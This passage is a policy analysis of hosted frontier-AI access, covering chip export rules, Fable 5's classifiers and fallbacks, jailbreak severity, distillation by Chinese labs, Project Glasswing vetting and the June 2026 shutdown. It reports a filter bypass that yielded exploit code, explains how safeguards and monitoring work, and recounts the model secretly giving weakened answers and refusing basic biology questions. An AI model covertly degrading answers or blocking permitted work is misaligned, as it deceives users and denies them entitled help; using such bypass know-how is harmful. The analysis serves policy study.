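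The rules on physical exports apply to companies as well as places. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the chips go to an office elsewhere. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy for some chips, replacing a presumption of refusal for certain exports to China and Macau with case-by-case review. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States, and the buyer must check its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

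On 19 November 2026, BIS brought its rules on renting chips much closer to its rules on buying them. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre supplying a "significant" volume of compute to companies from the embargoed countries or Macau. If a data centre takes on such customers later, whoever makes the change needs a licence. Centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop.

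The legal threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The chip in the example scores 1,000 × 16, or 16,000, so the threshold corresponds to 750 chips. Data centres count together if they are networked to work as one. The threshold may change, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

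At the assumed 40% utilisation, 750 chips would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, but under two minutes to do the fine-tuning job. The rule therefore seriously hinders training a frontier model on rented chips but barely hinders altering an open one. It also applies according to where a company has its headquarters, so it does not restrict a criminal group or a careless laboratory in a friendly country. A lender that complies with the rule still has to check for misuse itself.

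The rule also affects countries that want to host their own chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Sales to companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Brazil without this licence, but an exporter needs one to sell the same chips to a Brazilian public pool. This makes renting from an American company easier than building a publicly owned pool. A regional chip pool like the one in the Bridgetown proposal would face the same difficulty if one of these five countries hosted it.

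## Access through a hosted service

A Brazilian public computing pool that cannot get a licence for advanced chips can still pay to use a model in an American data centre. It holds neither the chips nor the model's weights, and the provider can check each question before the model answers. How much misuse the provider prevents depends on several layers of safeguards, each of which sometimes fails.

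Claude Fable 5 is a useful example because Anthropic released it in June 2026 and has described its safeguards and their side effects in unusual detail. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is open only to selected organisations. At launch, Anthropic warned that without safeguards, people could use the model's skills in areas such as cyber security to cause serious damage. Most of the evidence that the safeguards work comes from Anthropic, which sells the model, though outside testers supplied some of it.

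### From sign-up to ban

Account checks are the first safeguard. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. After finding thousands of fraudulent accounts, it tightened its checks on universities, security researchers and start-ups, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Such checks are less reliable at identifying the person using an account. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when the US government ordered the company in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals, it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it closed Fable 5 to everyone. An agreement to share a model with named institutes therefore relies on those institutes to know who is using their accounts.

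The model is also trained to refuse harmful requests, but users can sometimes get past these refusals with unusual prompts, known as jailbreaks. Letting customers fine-tune a hosted model increases the risk of misuse, because further training can weaken the refusals.

Filters catch some of what the refusals miss. Anthropic's filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during the conversation. Fable 5 launched with classifiers for cyber security, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. When a classifier flags a request, the service passes it to an older and weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

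The newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains how the filter works in Claude Opus 5, a later model. For every request, a probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it calculates while producing an answer. The probe passes anything suspicious to a second model, which judges the input and the output. The checks also cover files, search results and anything else the model reads, which matters because an AI agent may read hundreds of pages for every line its user types.

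Filtering requests in two stages helps because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 99% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It stops 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. If a second check of the flagged requests clears 95% of the harmless ones and still catches 99% of the harmful ones, about 500 harmless requests and 98 harmful ones remain blocked. These rates are assumed, but at any realistic rates most of the people a filter stops will be innocent. A provider should therefore not ban someone over a single flag, and needs a record of the account's other activity.

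Anthropic began keeping all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from people who reach the models through other companies' clouds. It wanted the records to find new jailbreaks and attacks spread across many requests, and to reduce false alarms. It promised not to train models on the data, to log each time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

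Letting Anthropic keep records for 30 days is a lot to ask of a foreign government. A health ministry's questions about an outbreak, for example, would stay for a month on the servers of a company under another country's jurisdiction. Business customers objected too, and Anthropic changed the rule in September. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the new system, in which customers store the data in cloud infrastructure that they control and, by default, do any human review themselves. Anthropic's software still checks for misuse. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no retention at all, although Anthropic called the 30 days of records necessary in June.

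The new arrangement suits a bank that worries about a rogue employee. It is less suitable for a sharing agreement in which the provider worries about misuse by the recipient government, because the ministry would be reviewing its own conduct. A review panel with members from both countries could solve this if the recipient were willing to show its records to foreigners.

As a last layer, the provider monitors past use and warns or bans users. Analysts can find patterns across a month of requests that no filter could detect in a single request. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports one example. A ban cannot take back answers already given, so it is more useful the earlier it comes. It works best against projects that need many rounds of questions, as most laboratory work does, and worst against someone who needs a single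 piece of information.

### Where the filters draw the line

A classifier that sees a question about a software flaw usually has little evidence of whether the person means to repair the flaw or exploit it. Anthropic therefore sorts cyber requests by how much they would help an attacker compared with a defender:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
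| High-risk dual use | Authorised test attacks on a client's network, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block, until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing repairs, studying past attacks | Allow, with some false alarms |

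Anthropic calls the blocked part of the third row a safety margin. The company sets the classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful request has to look very innocent to get through. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The boundary between the second and third rows moves as other companies' models improve. Finding a flaw counts as low-risk if other widely available models can find it, and as high-risk otherwise, so each improvement in a rival's model gives Anthropic a reason to allow more. In September, Anthropic began to let Fable 5.1 find vulnerabilities, but not write exploits for them. It said users of its coding tool could expect around 60% fewer interventions from the cyber filters because of this and other changes. Some of that drop comes from the more permissive rule, so the 60% does not measure how much more accurate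 the filters became.

This builds the moving baseline of the "boiling frog" scenario into a filter. Each decision is reasonable on its own, since blocking help that an attacker can get elsewhere only inconveniences defenders. But the set of permitted tasks can grow without any change in the contract, so a government that relies on the filter should ask to be notified when that happens.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

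Anthropic ranks jailbreaks by how much they unblock. In a minor jailbreak, the user gets an answer inside the safety margin, which the filter blocks only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one kind of dangerous help, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of it. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as any prompt, script or surrounding software that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards.

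A universal jailbreak adds more to the estimate of misuse exposure than a narrow one, because it raises the share of people who get past the safeguards on every task, not just one. An attack usually involves several tasks, and everyone who learns the technique can use it for all of them.

Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for rewards, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Another outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful cyber requests, even when the partner used any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The partner tested only single requests, which are easier to defend against than a long conversation. The result is still much better than the one Zhang and colleagues reported for earlier models, when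 nearly 90% of the novices with AI showed no sign of difficulty with the safeguards.

Three days after the launch, the US government acted on a report that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the filters. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic therefore classed the jailbreak as minor. The comparison is good evidence that these results gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the technique might have produced on harder targets.

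Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also causes more false alarms during ordinary programming.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic says it suspects that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is "not currently possible" for any provider. The company expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak. It aims for what security engineers call defence in depth, making narrow jailbreaks useless for serious attacks and universal ones so slow and costly to find that monitoring catches the attacker first.

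The toy case from earlier shows why this can work. It assumed that 5% of people who intend harm get past a hosted model's safeguards. Suppose that a universal jailbreak becomes public and raises the share to 90%, and that the provider needs a week to block it. The average over the year is then:

(51 × 5% + 1 × 90%) / 52 ≈ 6.6%

A jailbreak that works for a week raises the expected number of successful misusers in a year only from 0.05 to about 0.07, because the provider can repair the filter for every user at once, which nobody can do for published weights. This estimate assumes that attempts are spread evenly over the year, but attackers who hear about a jailbreak will hurry to use it before the repair. If all of the year's attempts fell in that week, the figure would be 0.9. Fast detection therefore matters at least as much as strong filters, and customers who opt out of data retention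 make detection slower.

Providers and governments also have no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that runs from 0 to 4, with each step several times as serious as the last. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. In one worked example, a jailbreak that led a model to Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have scored high in December 2021, when the flaw became public, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

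In June, Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported no critical-severity jailbreak, meaning none at level 4 on the severity scale. The September claim is narrower, because a universal jailbreak that took specialists months to find could score below 4. A recipient or regulator should therefore ask how many jailbreaks have been confirmed at each level and how long each remained open.

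### What over-blocking costs scientists

At launch, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback to a weaker model, but the filters affected some users far more than others. Biologists could hardly use Fable 5 because Anthropic had blocked almost every biology question, while programmers might never notice the filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a fallback. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

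Anthropic did this knowingly. It thought Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere, and it did not yet have a filter that could separate dangerous biology from the rest. Even people find the two difficult to separate. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months.

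In August, Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by about 85% by rewriting the filter's rules with expert advice and retraining it. Most of the benefit went to patients, students and doctors. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, by then to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Fable 5.2, released in November, still has strong biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

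When a filter sends a scientist's question to a fallback model, the scientist still gets an answer, so the loss depends on the gap between the two models. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of AI agents on scientific research tasks, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%. The difference is within the margin of error, so a biologist who was sent to Opus 5 in August may have lost little on tasks of that kind. A few weeks later, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%. Scientists lose more under an equally strict filter as the best model improves and the fallback stays the same. Anthropic ran these tests with the safeguards on, which probably lowered both Fable scores, because Opus 5 answered the biology questions that the filters caught.

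The laboratory that wanted a small protein to attach to a virus is an example of what they lose. Fable would not answer its request, because it is molecular design. In Anthropic's own tests across 12 targets, nearly 50% of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed attached to their targets, compared with a typical 10–15% in the field. If each design is an independent attempt, the laboratory needs to make and test five designs to be 95% sure of at least one success at a 50% rate, and between 19 and 29 at 10–15%. For a laboratory with little money, that difference could decide whether the project goes ahead. A good specialist tool might do better than the typical rate, which would make the loss smaller.

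Some blocked scientists will turn to open-weight models, whose use nobody monitors. If most of those who leave are honest, this does little direct harm, but it leaves the provider with fewer ordinary biology requests. The provider needs these examples of honest work to make its filter more precise.

The broad filter was a defensible temporary choice for a company launching a general product, because the possible harm was very large and most users lost nothing. But it defeats much of the purpose of a programme to share AI with countries that need vaccines and diagnostic tests. A ministry that accepts public access to Fable as its share of frontier AI gets the full model for programming and accounting, but an older model for drug development. Anthropic's answer is to vet professional biologists and give them a version with looser filters, so preventing misuse depends more on the account check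 than on the classifier.

A recipient can at least work around a block it knows about. At launch, Anthropic also had Fable 5 give weakened answers to some questions about building frontier AI, without telling users. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that nobody could trust a tool that might be giving weakened answers, and within days Anthropic replaced the hidden weakening with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Even with so little traffic affected, a foreign laboratory could not have known whether its own work was included. Any agreement on hosted access should require the provider to disclose every such restriction.

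### Copying a model through its answers

The filters for hacking and biology screen for dangerous requests. Distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, is harder to police because each request can be harmless.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude in this way. It said they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, breaching its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China.

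| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy censors |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by AI agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, understanding images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

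MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before the company had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. Anthropic has high confidence about which company ran each campaign, based on its own records, which outsiders cannot check, and in some cases on what other companies saw.

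The simplest form of copying is imitation, in which the weaker model learns to produce the kind of answer the stronger one gave. A copier can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts, then use the grades in reinforcement learning, or have it invent practice tasks. The weaker model gains skills used in the kinds of task the copier asked about, such as dividing a programming job into steps or noticing and recovering from a mistake.

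An organization that copies a hosted model by training its own model on the answers does not get the weights, or any knowledge that never appears in an answer. It still needs a capable model to train, which means paying for pre-training or downloading an open-weight model, and engineers who can tell good answers from bad ones. Copying therefore helps a laboratory already close to the frontier much more than it helps a ministry with no AI team.

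Assume that each of the 16 million answers was 1,000 tokens long. That makes 16 billion tokens, which would cost $800,000 at Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens. Training a model with 5 billion active weights on them once takes:

6 × (5 × 10⁹) × (16 × 10⁹) = 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations

The pool of a thousand chips would need 20 minutes. Coding sessions can run to 10,000 tokens or more, and the accused companies' models may be much larger, so the real figures could be tens or hundreds of times as high. Even at $8 million, the answers would cost a small fraction of the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading system from scratch.

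Anthropic supports US limits on chip exports and argues that they slow large-scale copying of models, because the copying itself needs advanced chips. That is plausible for reinforcement learning, in which the weaker model has to make many attempts at each task. But imitation takes so little computing power that export limits will hardly affect it.

#### Why the safeguards stay behind

Most of a hosted model's safeguards are part of the service and do not appear in its answers, so a copy trained on those answers does not acquire them. The copy could in principle learn to refuse requests if its training data included the original's refusals, but a copier who wants coding ability has no reason to include them and can discard any it receives. Anthropic concludes that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

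Whoever copies the model can add safeguards, and companies that sell to the public usually do. These safeguards will reflect the copier's own priorities and its government's laws, and will offer little protection if the copier publishes the weights.

The original model's filters limit what a copier can take. If Fable passes virology questions to a weaker model, a copier cannot collect Fable's answers to them. But general skill may still carry over. A model that has learned from Claude how to plan a long experiment or fix a faulty program can apply that skill to dangerous biology if it already has the biological knowledge. How much carries over will vary by field, and the February figures contain no evidence on this.

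#### The dispute over ordinary practice

Developers commonly distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic calls distillation "widely used and legitimate", but objects to fraudulent accounts, breach of contract and copying by competitors.

*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published the day after the accusation, includes no reply from the three companies. It reports that many online commentators saw little difference between the alleged copying and Anthropic's own conduct. Several months earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train Claude. The comparison weakens Anthropic's moral standing but doesn't affect whether the copies are dangerous.

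In June, Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had yet found. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when the state-owned *Global Times* published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who describes distillation as a widely adopted way of making models smaller. He regards the accusations as an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and hold back China's development.

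Tian is right about the technique, but his reply does not address the fake accounts. He also has a point that matters to countries outside the dispute. If providers treat all learning from a model's answers as theft, a university in Kenya that trains a small Swahili medical assistant on Claude's answers could breach the same terms MiniMax did. An agreement on hosted access should state which kinds of training on the model's answers it permits.

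#### How much copying contributes

Anthropic claimed in February that the rapid progress of the Chinese laboratories depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it published no measurement to support this. The three companies collected such different numbers of answers that one explanation is unlikely to fit them all. Assuming 1,000 tokens an answer, DeepSeek collected 150 million tokens, about as much text as 1,500 books, and MiniMax collected more than 80 times as much. DeepSeek's total would be very little for teaching a model broad skills by imitation, though it could be more useful if the answers were grades of the model's own output.

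On 8 September, US agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of model distillation in an advisory, and Anthropic has attributed campaigns to seven laboratories. Neither disclosure includes an estimate of how much copying contributes to Chinese AI overall, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). These reports make it more likely that distillation is common, but they add little evidence about how well it works.

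Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly barred his researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. Zhang evidently expected distillation to help, but his expectation is only weak evidence that it does. Comparing ByteDance's models with its competitors' wouldn't settle the question, because the companies differ in too many other ways. A better test would train two copies of the same open-weight model with the same computing power, one on a frontier model's answers and one on data from other sources, and compare them on both ordinary and dangerous tasks.

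The uncertainty matters when deciding whether to share hosted access because copying can turn hosted access into published weights. In the toy case, suppose there is a 1% chance that a recipient copies half of the hosted model's uplift into its own model and publishes the weights, which a million people download. The expected number of successful misusers is 0.9. Each has half the uplift, so this is equivalent to 0.45 misusers with all of it, nine times the 0.05 expected from direct misuse of the hosted model.

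The full figure applies only if the recipient could not have copied the model without the agreement, and the use of fraudulent accounts suggests that a determined laboratory often can. The figure is therefore largest for an institution that has the engineers to train a good model, has no other access to frontier models, and holds a quota large enough for copying to pass as research. Fable's classifier for distillation sends suspicious requests to the weaker model, and Anthropic strengthened its protections in Fable 5.1. A provider can also ask a recipient with a large quota to explain its heaviest use, which would take an honest research programme an afternoon.

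## Access for vetted organisations and its withdrawal

The filters that stop a criminal from using Fable 5 to break into a power company also stop the company's own engineers from using it to test their defences. A provider can serve the engineers through vetted access, which means checking their organisation in advance and then giving it a model with fewer filters. The best-documented example is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic lets chosen organisations use its Mythos models to find and repair flaws in important software. Members use the model on Anthropic's service and do not receive the weights, so Anthropic can cut them off at any time. The US government can also have users cut off. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to shut out every foreign user, for reasons unrelated to anything most of them had done.

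### How Project Glasswing chooses its members

Anthropic started Glasswing in early April 2026 with roughly 50 partners. Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among them. The partners received Claude Mythos Preview, which by June had helped them find more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The expansion added more organisations from power, water, health care, communications and hardware, sectors with few members in the first group.

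New members must meet Anthropic's security requirements before they get access. The announcement does not list them, so a government judging the scheme would have to ask Anthropic. Anthropic chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if someone attacked it successfully. For most members, it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

That is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool. Many of the new members maintain software that other organisations run, and when such a vendor repairs a flaw, it protects its customers in every country, including countries with no member. But the estimate measures how much good a member could do with the model, not how likely its staff are to misuse it. It also favours large organisations. A water company that serves five million people cannot come near 100 million unless it writes code that others use, and it may run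 old, locally written software that no vendor in the programme will check. *The Making of a Mythos*, from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, describes the result as an asymmetry in access and recommends that India update or replace the old systems in its critical infrastructure.

Anthropic's choices about access can look odd even within one country. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in April the US National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos Preview while CISA, the civilian agency that helps protect American networks, had no access. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do.

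### What vetting removes and what it leaves

Vetting cuts the number of users and takes away their anonymity. Whether that makes up for the missing filters depends on the numbers. Suppose that each of Glasswing's 200 or so members lets ten employees use the model, and that 90% of those who intend harm get the help they want because the filters are mostly off. If employees are as likely to intend harm as the public in the earlier toy case, the expected number of successful misusers is:

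2,000 × 1/10,000 × 90% = 0.18

The hosted model with full filters and 10,000 users had 0.05 expected misusers. To match it, vetting must also reduce the share of users who intend harm from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 36,000. That seems achievable when every user is identified and has a job to lose. However, a security engineer who turns to crime can do more with Mythos than a novice could, so the same number of misusers could do more harm if they are vetted professionals.

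Malicious insiders are hard to spot because their ordinary work resembles an attack. An engineer who searches a bank's software for flaws is doing what the programme is for, and a provider cannot tell from her requests that she plans to sell a flaw she finds. Her employer is more likely to notice, because it knows which systems she should be working on and whether she reported what she found. A vetting agreement should therefore require members to keep a register of authorised projects and compare it with the usage records.

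Stolen accounts become a bigger problem as the programme grows. If each member has a 1% chance a year of losing control of an account, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 40% with 50 members and 87% with 200. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. At the same rate, 200,000 members would suffer about 2,000 thefts a year. Account theft is much less serious than the theft of weights because the provider can close a stolen account, but a thief may need only a few hours to find a usable flaw.

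A programme of that size cannot rely on vetting alone and would need to restore some of its filters. Anthropic plans something like this in its Cyber Verification Program, which is meant to give many more organisations Mythos-level abilities for specific defensive tasks. If a hospital has permission only to scan its own code, a thief who uses its account to attack a bank's network should set off an alarm.

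States differ from other recipients because they may misuse a model as a matter of policy. The NSA, for example, protects some American systems but also breaks into foreign ones. Such an agency can report a flaw to the vendor or keep it for spying, and its requests to the model would look the same either way. Checking the agency's identity or its computers does not prevent this misuse. A provider could require the agency to report every flaw to the vendor within, say, 90 days, and the provider could use its own records to check whether the agency complied. Few intelligence services would agree to this, which is a reason to give access to a country's civilian cyber agency instead.

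### The order of June 2026

The White House issued an executive order on 2 June, the day Glasswing expanded. The order invited developers to submit advanced models for up to 30 days of security review before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic showed the government its new model early, then released it on 9 June to the public as Fable 5 and to a small number of Glasswing members as Mythos 5.

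At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The requirement applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a Canadian working in Texas, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not explain the security concern, which Anthropic traced to the Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Fable 5. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it shut down both models for every customer, including Americans. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

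The shutdown also affected people who had never opened a Claude account. Many companies build Claude into their own sales, programming or customer-service software, and some of that software switches to the newest model automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to trace every such connection, because a foreign employee could be using a controlled model indirectly without knowing it.

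Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, names Cisco and Dragos, an industrial cyber security company, among the organisations that kept the older Mythos Preview. Both companies are American. ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency, lost its access. Constantin concludes that access depended on the export rule rather than merit. ENISA's job is to help European governments defend their networks, so it was a strong candidate to keep the model under Glasswing's own test of how many people an attack could affect.

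| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing members |
| 12 June | No customer | No customer |
| 26 June | No customer | Over 100 US companies and federal agencies |
| 1 July | The public | US organisations, while talks continued about foreign members |

A second letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed the partial return on 26 June. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number of partners at over 100 companies and agencies. In two weeks, the government had gone from a test of each user's nationality to a test of the user's employer.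 An AI company can apply the second test much more easily, because an employer such as a bank already knows who its staff are and can vouch for them.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day after a 19-day absence. By then Anthropic had trained its new filter against the jailbreak. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside computing power for government testing. Anthropic was still negotiating to restore Mythos 5 to the foreign members of Glasswing.

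#### Why the controls ended so soon

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. Anthropic's tests support the premise that they were available, since the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as the jailbroken Fable 5. But the government got a better filter and a list of promises before it lifted the controls, so they may have ended because they had worked as a bargaining tool. If Cody is right, a government will find it hard to withhold a model whenever rivals are close behind, but if the controls worked as a bargaining tool, it has good reason to use them again.

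Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, points out that export controls on digital goods have historically fared far worse than controls on physical ones. That record is a strong reason to worry about controlling model weights, since anyone who has them can copy them. Hosted access is also digital, but the provider can cut it off. The June order took effect worldwide within hours, and no customer had a copy to keep using. However, the order stopped far more use than anyone had a reason to stop.

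#### The legal grounds

Before June, American officials had not treated using a hosted model as an export, in line with BIS's long-standing position on cloud computing. Mayer Brown notes that a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

The letter cited two grounds, a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation against exports that could end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that what the models could do gave a factual basis for worrying about those services. But it knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

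Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to have the order struck down, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. Anthropic objected publicly but chose to negotiate. It held that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It also argued that if every narrow jailbreak were grounds for a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model.

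### What revocable access costs the recipient

A shutdown limits misuse because it ends everyone's access at once. If the jailbreak had been as serious as the government feared, the shutdown would have cut off attackers everywhere, including any who had already succeeded.

This protection makes recipients depend on decisions they cannot influence. A ministry can make its own staff obey the terms of use, but it can do nothing about a jailbreak that researchers find at an American company, or a quarrel between that company and Washington. A contract with the provider is little help, because the provider cannot promise to do what its government forbids. Only the government of the country where the model runs can give a meaningful assurance of continued access, and in June the US government changed its policy twice in under three weeks.

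For most users, losing the best model for a short time is better than never having it. A customer who lost Fable 5 for 19 days would have had it for about 95% of a full year, and could have used Opus 4.8 during the gap. Relying entirely on open-weight models would have left the same customer around four months behind the frontier all year. On those figures, a university or a tax office should choose hosted access and accept the interruptions.

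The comparison is less favourable for a cyber security agency or a hospital network. On 12 June, nobody knew whether the shutdown would last 19 days or be permanent. Political cut-offs are also most likely during a crisis between countries, when an agency defending against attacks would most need the model. These organisations have good reason to keep an open-weight model on their own machines as a backup, and to practise switching to it. Those that can afford more may seek a custodial copy of a frontier model, or enough computing power to improve an open one.

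Each of these protects the recipient by moving use to where the provider cannot monitor it. If 6% of the hosted model's users in the toy case moved to an equally capable, unmonitored model, the expected number of successful misusers would double, from 0.05 to 0.10. Today's public open-weight models are weaker than that, and anyone who intends harm can already download them, so the increase in misuse is smaller when honest users move to them. The doubling is a more realistic estimate if a government responds to a cut-off by obtaining its own frontier weights.

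A provider that wants recipients to accept monitoring therefore has reason to be restrained in withdrawing access. It could agree in advance on the grounds for ending access, close individual accounts before cutting off a whole country, and keep an older model available whenever it withdraws a new one. It should keep the right to act immediately in an emergency, but could promise a review within days, with the recipient present. These terms would not have bound the US government in June unless it had also signed the agreement.

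The next cut-off may be harder on foreign users. Anthropic had to close Fable 5 to everyone, so American customers had as much reason as foreign ones to want it back. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If the company can distinguish users by nationality next time, Americans will keep their access, and there will be much less pressure in the United States to restore it for anyone else.

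*Locked in*, published in November 2026 by the British think tank IPPR, sets out two responses to this dependence. One camp thinks the UK cannot compete and should negotiate the best access it can get. The other wants the UK to spread its reliance beyond the United States and build technology that other countries depend on. The paper favours managing the dependence jointly with other middle powers, on the grounds that the UK is unlikely to control anything indispensable alone. This could give recipients some bargaining power, since cutting off a group that supplied something American developers needed could harm both sides. It would take years, though, and the members would first have to trust one another not to strike separate deals.

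### India's six-month wait for Mythos

By 29 April, within weeks of Glasswing's launch, India's government was in talks with the United States and Anthropic to get Mythos for Indian companies, according to Kumar (2026), in *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*. India needed access because its companies write software that banks and governments in other countries use. In May, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were among the companies testing their products for flaws that Mythos might expose, and Infosys wanted to prepare fixes for its widely used Finacle banking software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026).

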